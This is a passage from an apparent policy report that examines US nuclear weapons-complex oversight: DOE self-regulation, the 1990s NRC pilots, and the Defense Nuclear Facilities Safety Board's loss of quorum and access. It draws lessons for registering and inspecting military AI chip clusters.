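Part of the difference in quality between these lists may come from the military's own interest in them:

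| List | What the armed forces gain from an entry | Who might notice a missing or false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Very little | Auditors comparing documents |
| Radio frequencies | Protection from interference | Other users of the same frequency |
| Nuclear material | Control over material that thieves could use in a bomb | The other party to a shipment |
| Satellites | A clear legal claim to the object | Anyone who can track it |

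The Pentagon had a reason to list fewer data centers in its inventory, because each one it added made it harder to meet the government's goal of closing 40% by September 2015. It had closed 568, which was only 18% of the 3,115 on its list but would have been 74% of the 772 on the 2010 list. Many of the closed sites were probably small rooms that the 2010 list did not include, so the 74% figure overstates the department's progress. The DoD Inspector General did not accuse anyone of hiding rooms to meet the goal.

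With radio, the armed forces have the opposite incentive and want NTIA to know about most of their transmitters. If the Air Force sets up a radar without telling NTIA, the office may assign the same frequency to someone nearby, and the radar may stop working properly.

A chip registry would not offer this benefit automatically, because an unlisted cluster works as well as a listed one. Its designers could add a benefit for registering. For example, Congress could release money for an agency's next purchase of AI chips only after the agency had registered the last batch. The designers should also avoid the inventory's mistake of tying each entry to a closure target, because an agency that expected to lose chips by declaring them would have a strong reason to call its next cluster something else.

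## Why does the US Energy Department regulate the safety of its own weapons complex?

The US Energy Department maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and it also writes and enforces most of the safety rules at the plants and laboratories that do the work. This self-regulation dates from 1946, and the department nearly gave it up in the 1990s.

The department is a civilian agency, so the weapons complex has always had civilian management. The dispute was about whether a separate civilian agency that does not maintain warheads should be able to give the complex orders. A registry that only listed clusters would raise a milder version of this question.

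### How the operator became the regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that took over the wartime bomb laboratories and had sole control of nuclear technology in the United States. There was no private nuclear industry, and most of the commission's work was secret, so few outsiders could have checked it. Stephens and Coleman note in *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities* that the act required the commission to consider nuclear safety but did not specify how. In 1947 the commission's own safety advisers called for significant improvements, especially in waste handling.

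The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under license. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety while still making weapons. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), in *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*, describe how these duties conflicted in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi 1 reactor in Monroe, Michigan. The commission's expert advisers warned that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission withheld the warning from Michigan's governor and from its own oversight committee in Congress. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while his staff were still reviewing the application, and the commission later issued a conditional permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without harming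 the public.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and split up its work. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the rest, including the weapons complex, went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Carl Paperiello, an NRC official, explained in the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999) that the people who regulated the civilian sector had never regulated the commission's own operations. They therefore brought no responsibility for weapons plants with them when they moved to the NRC.

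Legal definitions also protect the department's self-regulation. Any "person" who runs a reactor needs an NRC license, but the term excludes the Energy Department and its contractors, which run most of the department's sites. A compute registry law that excluded contractors in the same way would miss the commercial cloud regions used for secret work.

The department also kept control of worker safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects most American workers, but its 1970 law bars it from acting where another federal agency enforces its own safety rules. Mande (1999), testifying for OSHA, told Congress that private employers at the department's sites were therefore exempt from OSHA enforcement. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) called the department the only federal agency whose facilities were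 essentially exempt from both NRC and OSHA regulation. The department had 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites, and its defense and cleanup programs funded 80% of them.

Pollution was the main exception to self-regulation. GAO found that the department and its predecessors had paid little attention to the environment until 1984, when an environmental group won a lawsuit that made the department subject to hazardous-waste law. Since then, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states have regulated most of the pollution from the department's sites. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise the department on its weapons sites, but gave the board no power to issue orders.

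### The attempt to bring in the NRC

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that she would seek outside regulation of worker safety. Four House members went further in February 1994 with a bill that would have required an NRC license for every new weapons or research facility and set up a presidential commission to consider the existing ones. At a hearing in March, John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, supported NRC regulation of the weapons sites. The chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) opposed it, and the department asked for time to study the idea (DNFSB, 1998). The bill never came to a vote.

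O'Leary then set up an advisory committee, which Ahearne co-chaired. It held eight two-day public meetings in 1995 and recommended in December that an existing agency, either the NRC or a restructured Safety Board, regulate safety at all of the department's nuclear facilities. Under its plan, OSHA would protect workers and the EPA would keep its environmental role. The committee found that the department had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny, and it considered the widespread contamination at the sites "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed."

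According to GAO, the committee's proposal for outside regulation would have left the department in charge of the safety of nuclear explosives and, at least at first, of safeguards and security, which include guarding nuclear material and tracking how much there is. This tracking is the closest thing in the weapons complex to a compute registry, and even the committee did not propose giving it to an outside regulator right away.

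The department's acting under secretary wrote to the Safety Board that he would lead a task force to plan the move to outside regulation (Grumbly 1996). The task force had 22 members, all federal employees and most from the department. In December 1996 it presented two main options. Under the first, the NRC and the Safety Board would share the work permanently, at a combined cost of $50–60 million a year. Under the second, the NRC would take over all the facilities within about ten years and absorb the Board's remaining staff, at $150–200 million a year. The NRC had estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more people for the whole job.

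These figures covered only the regulators' costs. The department estimated that adapting to NRC regulation would cost it between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion, including spending after the tenth year. The lower figure depended on one broad license covering many buildings and on the department's contractors becoming more productive, as commercial nuclear operators had.

O'Leary chose the all-NRC option, starting with the research laboratories and ending with the weapons sites. She left office in January 1997, before the department had sent Congress a bill. The NRC voted in March to support the plan, but O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted to test it first. In November 1997 he and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed that the NRC would simulate regulation at six to ten sites over two years. NRC staff would inspect each site and judge it by their own standards, but they could not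 order changes.

The department offered no weapons sites for the pilots. The NRC was willing to defer questions about those sites until the pilots had ended, and Jackson thought experience at simpler sites would help answer them. GAO objected that none of the first three pilot sites had a nuclear reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although these were the reason for seeking outside regulation.

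### What the inspectors found

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a research center in California, was the easiest case. NRC staff found no significant safety problems, prepared a mock license and estimated that regulating the laboratory would take about a fifth of one employee's time each year. The laboratory's radiation safety officer, who was taking direction from three parts of the Energy Department, would have had one regulator under the NRC.

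The NRC examined a center at Oak Ridge in Tennessee where technicians process intensely radioactive heavy elements by remote control behind thick shielding. The center also appeared safe. NRC rules would normally have required alarms to detect an accidental chain reaction, but the staff thought the shielding and the limits on the amount of material justified a waiver. They also found a gap in NRC rules, because no NRC licensee had ever held enough of these elements for a chain reaction.

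The last pilot site was a pool at Savannah River in South Carolina that stored used fuel from research reactors, including highly enriched uranium from abroad. The staff found no safety problems there either, but the pool would not have met the NRC's requirements for controlling and accounting for nuclear material. The two agencies used different methods, so this does not mean any uranium was missing.

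The department did not seem to want the NRC to regulate safeguards, and the dispute delayed the joint report on Savannah River. In NRC's *Legislation to Improve Safety and Security Oversight of the Department of Energy* (2000), the commission asked Congress for explicit authority over safeguards because they were closely linked to safety. Of the evidence from the pilots, this episode bears most directly on a compute registry, because the requirement that the pool failed concerned counting what was there, and the department wanted to keep doing that counting itself.

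OSHA found more to correct, listing 75 alleged violations at Oak Ridge and 62 at Berkeley, many of them serious. Two hazards at Oak Ridge posed an immediate danger, and the department had them fixed. Both were in facilities leased to private companies, where OSHA had not yet formally taken charge and the department's own protections did not fully apply. The Army's leases for private data centers could leave a similar gap in a registry if the military and civilian offices each assumed the other was counting the chips.

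Mande also warned that contractors could use security clearances and site-specific training to hinder inspectors' access. OSHA normally arrives unannounced, but for the pilots it had agreed with the department in advance on which areas to inspect, so an unannounced visit might have found more problems.

### Why the effort stopped

Bill Richardson, who had replaced Peña in 1998, wrote to Congress on February 19, 1999, that the department would not propose a law on outside regulation. Michaels (1999), the assistant secretary responsible for safety, explained the decision to Congress two weeks later. It was unclear whether the department or its contractors should hold the licenses. The NRC had no authority over particle accelerators, so the states would have to regulate those. Some older buildings had no original construction plans, which made it hard to judge them by NRC standards, and upgrading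 them might be expensive. Michaels said that many of the expected benefits "have not been demonstrated" and that the costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them.

The NRC thought most of these problems could be solved. In March 1999 it licensed the department to store damaged fuel from the Three Mile Island reactor at a site in Idaho, and in doing so settled several of the same questions, including who would hold the license. In July the NRC (1999) announced that its task force saw little or no need for changes at the pilot sites. Dicus (1999), by then the NRC's chairman, told Congress in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* that the commission could regulate the whole department if it had enough money and staff, but cautioned that the pilot sites did not represent the whole complex.

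The two agencies disagreed most about money. The department estimated that moving to NRC regulation would cost it $7–23 million at the three sites, and as much as $75 million more at Berkeley if the NRC insisted on the prompt removal of two disused accelerators. Jones (1999), testifying for GAO in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*, called the department's estimates inflated. The laboratory had always planned to dismantle the accelerators, and its staff now expected to do it for about half that price. The department had taken the $75 million figure from a 1992 report even though the laboratory had supplied newer figures.

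The department also counted $4 million for the alarms at Oak Ridge, although NRC officials had told it that they would probably waive the requirement for them. At Savannah River it expected to spend $5.3 million to $12.8 million on the transition. One NRC staff member told the commissioners that the pool there would be very expensive, and the staff thought most of the money would go on separating its administration from that of the rest of the site.

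By then the agencies had given up on a shared account of the pilots. NRC staff said that they had agreed with the department in May 1998 on a section about the value of outside regulation, but that the department had since cut most of it. The pilots may have influenced Richardson, but he sent his letter before any of the three reports was final.

In the fall of 1998, House and Senate negotiators called the Berkeley pilot "completely inadequate" because OSHA and state and local authorities had not taken part. They also directed the department not to simulate regulation at sites that did weapons work, which made a full test impossible.

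A House bill in 2000, H.R. 3907, would have put the NRC in charge of nuclear safety and OSHA in charge of worker safety at all of the department's facilities. The NRC supported the bill "in spirit" but warned that taking on potentially hundreds of complex sites at once would probably overwhelm its staff. Jones (2000) also doubted that the agencies could meet the bill's timetable. Congress had already reorganized the weapons complex in October 1999, out of concern for security rather than safety, when it created the NNSA but kept it inside the Energy Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy*.

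The department's position was essentially the same in 2002, according to GAO's *Department of Energy*, and the department still regulates nuclear safety in the weapons complex.

### The case for an outside regulator

Dicus argued that NRC regulation would remove a conflict of interest. A department that both runs and regulates a plant has to decide whether to spend money on output or on repairs. OSHA saw signs of this conflict in the pilots, where the timing of repairs often depended on the budget. When the department could not fix a hazard immediately, it took interim precautions and then tried to find the money.

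The pilot reports were a small example of the same conflict of interest, since the department helped write the evidence on whether it needed an outside regulator. The NRC also had a stake, because regulating the department would have brought it staff and money, although its commissioners insisted that they were not seeking wider jurisdiction.

Dicus also expected the NRC to impose "enforced discipline" on the department and its contractors, and there is good evidence that they needed it. She acknowledged that when people followed the department's requirements, a site was generally about as safe as it would be under the NRC's. But when NRC staff reviewed a research reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, they found several apparent breaches of the department's and the laboratory's own requirements, though none threatened safety.

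Enforcement was weak as well. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* found that since 1988 the department had issued enforceable rules in only two of the 11 safety areas it had originally proposed. The law exempted nonprofit contractors from paying about $600,000 of the $1.8 million in penalties the department had assessed.

The pilots provide less support for the claim that the NRC would have made the sites much safer, because its inspectors found little wrong. But the sites had volunteered, and those at Oak Ridge and Savannah River had recently revised their safety analyses, so neither side could reasonably use the pilots to judge an old plutonium plant.

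Jones gave public credibility as another important benefit, and laboratory officials at both Berkeley and Oak Ridge agreed.

### The Safety Board's case against one

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made the fullest case against outside regulation in November 1998. It had a stake in the outcome, since O'Leary's plan would have ended its independent existence, but its members also knew the weapons sites better than the NRC did.

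They were most worried about delay. If maintenance of the warheads stopped even briefly, they argued, other countries might doubt that the weapons would work, and the American nuclear deterrent would lose credibility. The Board relied heavily on a 1997 court case about the department's program for maintaining warheads without test explosions. Government officials had told the court that even a modest delay would have a serious impact. The officials were defending the program against a lawsuit, so they had a strong reason to stress the danger.

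The Board also expected opponents of nuclear weapons to exploit the NRC's licensing process, which gives outsiders opportunities for hearings and appeals. It cited a private uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose license application had failed after several years of hearings. The Board argued that if a weapons plant's application failed the same way, the NRC and the opponents could in effect overrule the president and Congress.

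The pilots could not test either claim, because the NRC held no contested hearings and visited no weapons sites. The danger seems real for a new plant that cannot open without a license, but it is smaller for an existing plant, which can keep running during inspections. Self-regulation also did not keep the weapons program out of court. Opponents brought the 1997 case under environmental law, and the judge declined to halt the program.

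The Board pointed out that it spent less than $15 million a year, a fraction of what full NRC regulation would cost. It also cited department data showing that regulation accounted for as much as 16% of annual operating costs at two uranium enrichment plants that had come under NRC oversight. GAO's findings discredit some of the department's cost estimates for the pilot sites, but they do not show that weapons plants would be cheap to regulate. The NRC was spending about $2.4 million a year just to advise the department on a complex waste project at Hanford in Washington State, where it did not expect to have a regulatory role until at least 2015.

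Much of the cost depended on what the department did with its own safety staff. The NRC's commissioners assumed that the department would cut back its oversight once the NRC took over, but the department expected to keep all of it. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan admitted that the country would gain little if the NRC simply became an extra layer of oversight. The Board had made much the same point in its report.

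The Board's defense of the department's safety record is less convincing. The Board cited a study that found the department's safety statistics had always compared favorably with private industry's, but OSHA found that injury and illness rates at the Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories were above the national average. Neither laboratory makes weapons, so their rates do not establish how safe the weapons plants were.

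Few of these objections would apply to a compute registry that only listed clusters. An agency would not need a license to open a data center, so the registrar could not delay it, and opponents would have no licensing hearing to join. Registration would mostly mean paperwork. If the registrar later gained the power to approve or stop training runs, the Board's arguments about delay would become relevant.

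### Private reactors outside NRC licensing

In the 1990s the question was whether the NRC should regulate the Energy Department's facilities. Since 2025 the department has been extending its own oversight to private reactors that would otherwise need NRC licenses. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the department to speed up its approval of test reactors and to approve at least three by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department selected 11 projects from ten companies. Ponangi and Lutz call the pace and scale unprecedented for the department.

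The department can approve these projects because it has long authorized research and test reactors under its own rules. A company that wants to sell power commercially will still need an NRC license. But in another May 2025 order, Trump told the NRC to speed up its review of designs the department or the Pentagon has already tested, and to consider only risks they have not addressed.

The administration blames the NRC for holding back nuclear power. In his order on the commission, Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation, and that it gave too much weight to remote risks. A small test reactor also poses less danger than a large power plant, which is a reasonable argument for simpler rules.

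In January 2026 National Public Radio revealed that the department had rewritten the safety and security directives for these projects without telling the public. In *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy*, a response for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Lyman (2026) objected that the department had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that left much to the companies' discretion. He also called it legally dubious to use the "test" label to avoid NRC licensing, and feared that the weaker standards would spread to commercial reactors. The department says that cutting unnecessary rules will encourage innovation without making reactors less safe.

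Page count is a poor measure of safety, and some of the old requirements may have been useless. The secrecy is harder to defend, because outside experts could not examine the changes before the department adopted them. Much like the Atomic Energy Commission with Fermi 1, the department is also trying to get new reactors running quickly while judging whether they are safe.

Developers can also avoid NRC licensing through military programs. The Army plans to issue its own permits for reactors in its Janus program, some of which may connect to the public grid, and the Energy Department is overseeing a mobile military reactor called Project Pele. The Air Force, by contrast, is seeking an NRC license for a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. These choices do not prove that developers always look for the weakest regulator, since the military has its own reasons to want reactors and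 the president ordered much of the change. But private companies can now use a legal exemption for the government's own reactors to build theirs without first going to the NRC.

An exemption for military clusters could likewise lead companies to put their chips on Army bases. They would have little incentive to do so if the civilian registry required only a short form, but much more if it also brought inspections or limits on training runs. The government could reduce that incentive by applying the same rules to a company's commercial chips wherever they were.

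## What has the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board achieved without power to give orders?

The Energy Department has kept control of nuclear safety in its weapons complex, but since 1989 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has checked its work. The Board provides advisory oversight, meaning that it is an outside body that may inspect and recommend but cannot give orders. For most of its history, the Board received the information it asked for and had some influence on how the department handles dangerous work. In 2026, when four of the Board's five seats were empty, the department began to refuse many of its requests.

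### The compromise of 1988

Two Senate committees proposed nuclear safety boards in 1987. The Committee on Governmental Affairs, under John Glenn, wanted an independent board that could make recommendations. The Armed Services Committee, under Sam Nunn, wanted a board that would advise the energy secretary, who would keep final responsibility for accepting or declining the advice. As the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later described them, neither proposal would have created a regulator.

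Nunn's committee thought the department had managed safety well. It quoted the National Academy of Sciences, which had found that the contractors running the department's reactors were at least ten times better than American industry at avoiding injuries that led to missed workdays. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) is less flattering, reporting that production had come before safety because of the urgency of the Cold War. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, legislators doubted that the department could police itself.

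In 1988 the House and Senate agreed on a board with broad powers to investigate but no power to give orders. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board has about 110 employees, roughly two-thirds of them in technical jobs. It oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites and keeps resident inspectors at five of those sites. Congress gave the Board $42 million for fiscal year 2026.

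The law requires the department to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information the Board considers necessary. Board staff hold security clearances, so the department cannot keep them out on grounds of secrecy alone. According to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a department official, the Board usually receives more than 3,000 documents a year. The Board can also issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and review the design of a new plant before construction starts. It can set a date by which the department must report on a safety problem. This "reporting requirement" is the closest the Board comes to giving an order, but it only obliges the department to explain itself, not to fix anything.

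### What the law leaves out

The Board has no authority over the Navy's reactor program or over the transport of nuclear weapons and material. The law also excludes facilities that do no defense work, plants belonging to the uranium enrichment company now called Centrus, and nuclear waste sites that the NRC licenses under a 1982 law.

The safety of the warheads themselves is also outside the Board's functions. At the Pantex plant, the Board oversees the safety of assembling and dismantling warheads, but not their design. Judging that work requires some knowledge of the weapon, so the law lets the Board see any information on warheads that it needs for its own job.

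The Board evidently reads the transport exclusion as covering only shipments between sites. In January 2024 it made a recommendation about moving radioactive material within Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the safety analysis had not considered accidents such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff.

### How a recommendation works

A formal recommendation goes through several steps:

1. The Board sends the energy secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
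2. It publishes the final version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments from the public.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must answer in writing.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the Board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The secretary then makes a final decision, publishes the reasons and reports to Congress.
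5. The department writes a plan for whatever the secretary has accepted, normally within 90 days. It is supposed to finish the work within a year of delivering the plan, or tell Congress why it can't.
6. The Board closes the recommendation when it is satisfied with the work.

If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, it must also send the recommendation to the president and the secretary of defense.

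Recommendation 2020-1 shows how long the fifth step can take. The Board objected that the department's nuclear safety rules were too vague to ensure that every site properly protected workers and the public. The secretary accepted the recommendation in 2021, and the department promised several new documents. The most important was an order that would make ambiguous requirements firm, which experts from industry, the department and the Board helped draft.

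The order was due on December 27, 2024. According to a January 2026 report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026), the department wrote in May 2025 that, because of internal changes, it could not say when it would finish the order or two related standards. Further steps in the plan depend on those three documents. By July 2026, five years after the secretary agreed, the department still had not delivered them.

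### What does acceptance prove?

By November 1998 the Board had issued 174 specific recommendations in 38 sets, and no energy secretary had rejected any of them. The Board cited this record when it argued that the weapons complex did not need an outside regulator.

A perfect record of acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems. The Board must consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible, and its members had good reason not to ask for anything the secretary would publicly refuse. They may have dropped or softened their most demanding proposals before anyone outside saw them. A secretary could also easily accept a recommendation and then leave the department to carry it out slowly.

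In 2012, the Board made a recommendation about a contaminated building at Savannah River. A fire there could have exposed more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above recommended annual limits, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018). The Energy Department accepted the recommendation and wrote a plan, but six years later it had still not resolved the problem to the Board's satisfaction.

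A rejection can be misleading as well. The secretary rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which called for better protection at the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. The Board then used its power to demand reports, and in October 2023 it required the department to report annually on its progress in upgrading the plants' safety systems. The department was evidently doing some of the work despite the rejection, though it missed the April 2026 deadline for one of the reports.

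The share of recommendations that secretaries accepted is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the plants became. A better measure would be the share that the department carried out in full and on time, but neither the Board nor GAO appears to have published that figure. GAO's 2025 review mostly covered how the Board was managed.

Changes in how the department worked are better signs of the Board's influence than the acceptance rate. In 1998 the Board took credit for moving the department from relying on experts' personal judgment to relying on written standards, and for getting it to plan work and safety together. By then the department had begun applying the same approach to hazardous work outside the Board's jurisdiction, though it had no obligation to.

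The Board also influenced the design of a huge waste treatment plant at Hanford. Whistleblowers had called the design unsafe, and the Board's engineers confirmed their warnings, according to Malone in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*. Congress held hearings, and the design changed. The Justice Department also accused the contractors of using defective equipment and lobbying illegally. The contractors denied this but settled in 2016 for $125 million. The Board could not have forced any of this, and it might not have happened without the whistleblowers. But as an outside body with engineers and access to the site, the Board was able to tell Congress that the complaints were sound.

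Nathan Anderson of GAO told Malone that the Board works through "the power of persuasion". His colleague Allison Bawden said secretaries may properly reject a recommendation because of its cost. She added that recommendations can slow work and reduce contractors' bonuses, so the Board has often been at odds with the people it advises.

### The first fight over access

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, a directive on how its staff should deal with the Board. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* reported that the order "sharply limits" the Board's access to contractors, who run most of the sites. The order also defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which would have put many dangers to workers outside the Board's oversight. That definition might have ruled out the 2012 recommendation about the contaminated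 building.

The Board questioned department officials at a public hearing that August. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the Board's staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information, including documents about safety problems at Los Alamos's plutonium facility and about a worker's complaint. The officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

The Board was in a poor position to fight. Reviews in 2018 found that its members were so divided that staff had lost confidence in them. Employee engagement and satisfaction scored about 39 out of 100 in a 2017 survey, though the score had risen to 70 by 2024.

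In December 2019 Congress settled the matter in the Board's favor by amending the law through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. The secretary may now refuse access only to an individual who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Every six months the Board must tell Congress which of its written requests the secretary denied. The department replaced its order in 2020. GAO found later that year that the department had wrongly tried to use the old order to give itself the power to decide what the Board could see.

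At Congress's direction, the two agencies signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and a supplement a few months later. They covered everyday matters such as which databases and meetings were open to Board staff. The arrangement seems to have worked for about three years. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) told Congress that it had no denials of access to report for the first half of the year.

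### How the Board lost its members

The Board has not had five confirmed members since 2017. It needs a quorum of three to take formal decisions, and it first lacked one from October 2023 to July 2024.

The board lost its quorum again at the end of January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, finished his second term on October 18. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left one member, Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027.

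Presidents of both parties let the seats go empty. DNFSB's *Press Releases* show that President Biden announced his intention to nominate Lee in February 2023, but the Senate did not confirm her until July 2024. When she took office, nearly two years of her five-year term had passed, because a term starts when the last one ends even if the seat is empty. Biden announced another nominee, William White, in May 2024, but White never joined the Board.

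The White House told Malone in the fall of 2025 that it was interviewing candidates. In November, NRC OIG's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) noted that the Senate had received no formal nominations. President Trump had still announced no nominees when Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* appeared in the summer of 2026. He had asked Congress to give the Board $45 million for 2027, more than it received in 2026, so the White House was not trying to close the agency through its budget.

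Congress had made the vacancies harder to avoid. Members could previously stay on after their terms expired until a successor arrived. The 2019 amendment ended this in most cases, and Board officials told GAO that the aim was to move out members who did not cooperate. A member may still stay on to preserve a quorum, but Summers could not because the Board had already lost its quorum.

### What could the Board still do?

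The Board kept its full powers for a while without a quorum. It issued its latest recommendation, on transport at Los Alamos, in January 2024, when it had only two members. GAO explained that after a year without a quorum, the Board can essentially offer only non-binding advice. That year ran out at the end of January 2026. The Board's recommendations were never binding, but it loses the procedure that forces the secretary to answer them in public.

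The Board continued its technical work. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the Board published a review of the Los Alamos plutonium facility in October 2025. The Board found that some of the facility's safety analysis rested on assumptions nobody could verify, and that the department was putting new capabilities ahead of safety upgrades. In a letter that month, Summers delegated some of his powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports.

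During the government shutdown that fall, the NNSA furloughed most of its federal employees while its contractors continued nuclear work. The DNFSB kept its own staff working (DNFSB, 2026).

Resident inspectors kept recording small failures as well as large ones. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) describes how workers sealed off part of a ventilation duct in the plutonium facility one week in May without telling the operations center. The duct was part of the building's barrier against radioactive leaks. Operations staff found the omission the next day and declared a violation of the safety rules.

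Bawden said in the fall of 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence that safety had worsened since the Board lost its quorum. Only nine months had passed by then, and serious nuclear accidents are rare, so a lack of accidents would not prove much.

### The department begins to refuse

NNSA began leaving requests from Board staff unanswered in October 2025. In January and February 2026 it withdrew their access to safety calls, reports and databases they had used for years, sometimes without telling them.

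On March 10 two senior officials, one of them Greg Sosson, sent a memorandum to the managers of the department's sites. It told them not to give the Board draft rules or other "executive deliberative information". If they believed that a request might go beyond the Board's authority, they were to hold back the information and refer the question to headquarters. In a letter on April 29, the DNFSB (2026) replied that this contradicted the law on several points:

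| Question | The department's memorandum | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the Board needs to see? | The department, if it thinks a request is outside the Board's authority | The Board, except where an individual lacks a clearance or has no need for the information |
| May the Board see draft rules? | No, only rules now in force | It must keep protected deliberative information from the public, which implies that it may receive it |
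| May it see information about warheads? | Generally not, because their safety is outside its functions | Yes, if it needs the information for its functions |

The Board has the stronger argument on all three points. Congress changed the law in 2019 because the department had taken much the same positions the year before. The department's case is stronger when it points out that some buildings at a weapons site are not defense nuclear facilities. NNSA said it excluded Board staff from planning meetings about its infrastructure partly because the meetings were largely about such buildings. But the Board had attended those meetings for a decade, and they also covered equipment that keeps nuclear facilities safe.

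The DNFSB (2026) told Congress on July 10 that these were the most significant access problems in its history. It counted eight denials in six months and a longer list of requests that the department had not answered. The refused documents included technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex. The Board also had to stop a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives there, where a stray current could be very dangerous.

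Delaying discussions with the Board can be as effective as refusing its advice, because advice is of little use after a decision has been made. NNSA leaders were considering exempting an underground laboratory in Nevada, used for experiments with plutonium, from fire safety requirements, including automatic sprinklers and other fire suppression. An expert analysis for NNSA had concluded that the exemption was not technically justified. Board staff tried for five months to discuss the matter, and in the meantime the leaders conditionally approved the exemption.

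A Board with one member was probably easier to ignore, but vacancies alone do not explain the change. Some career officials told the Board that the department was not responding to certain requests because the Board had no quorum, although the law requires cooperation with or without one, and department officials had assured GAO in 2025 that the Board's membership made no difference to their daily dealings. The Board reported no denials for the first half of 2025, even though it had no quorum for five of those six months. The department was also rewriting its safety rules and pressing its plants to produce more, which gave it new reasons to want fewer outsiders at its meetings.

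The public has also lost information. In the summer of 2026, the Board suspended the online posting of its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information. In August, *DOE's Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a post by the advocacy group SRS Watch, quoted the Seattle Times as reporting that the Board still had only one member and no quorum. The group later reported that the Board had warned of fire suppression problems at Savannah River National Laboratory before a fire there on October 28. At the end of November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

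### What a compute overseer could copy

A civilian overseer of military AI clusters could copy much of the Board's design. Its staff would need clearances and a legal right to enter any data hall they considered relevant. Suppose an agency declares 40,000 chips at a site and the overseer's inspectors count 60,000. The overseer could not order the agency to correct its entry, but it could recommend a correction, and the head of the agency would have 45 days to accept it or explain why not. If the numbers were secret, the overseer could announce publicly only that there was a discrepancy and send the figures to the intelligence committees in Congress.

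Advice might work better for a chip count than for nuclear safety. The secretary can reasonably argue that a new fire system at a tritium plant costs too much for the risk it removes. Correcting a register entry costs almost nothing, and an official who refused would have to dispute a physical count. The overseer would have a harder case to make if it began to recommend limits on what the chips could do.

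The compute overseer's jurisdiction would need to be defined more carefully than the Board's. NNSA now redacts the parts of its Nevada reports that it considers unrelated to defense nuclear facilities, and Board staff cannot check what was redacted. At a data center with both military and commercial halls, an agency could hide a whole hall the same way. A right to walk through the entire site would prevent this, even if the overseer could make recommendations about only part of it. The overseer should also be free to publish unclassified totals without waiting for agency review.

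The Board's dependence on appointments is the weakness that would be hardest to avoid copying. A president who disliked the overseer could end its formal recommendations after a year by leaving three of its five seats empty, without having to persuade Congress to abolish it. Congress could let members serve until their successors arrived, at the risk of keeping members who cannot work together. It could also give inspection powers directly to the staff. That would help, but the Board's staff had delegated powers in 2026, and the department still ignored many of their requests.

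An agency would have more reason to answer the overseer if it lost something by staying silent. If Congress made funding for new chips conditional on registration, it could also require a certificate that the overseer's inspectors had been inside the agency's last cluster. A permanent official would have to issue the certificate. Otherwise, a board with no members could block the purchase, and Congress would soon drop the rule.

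## What happened where civilian regulators had authority over military sites?

Civilian nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States license some military plants and have done so for decades. Russia withdrew similar authority from its civilian regulator in 1995, and India did the same in 2000. France keeps its military sites under a separate authority. A regulator that grants licenses can refuse to let a plant start up and can punish its operator, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can do neither.

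### Britain licenses its warhead factories

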